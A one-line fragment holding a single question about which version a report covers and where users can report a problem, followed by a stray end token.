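- Which version does the report describe, and where can users report a problem?
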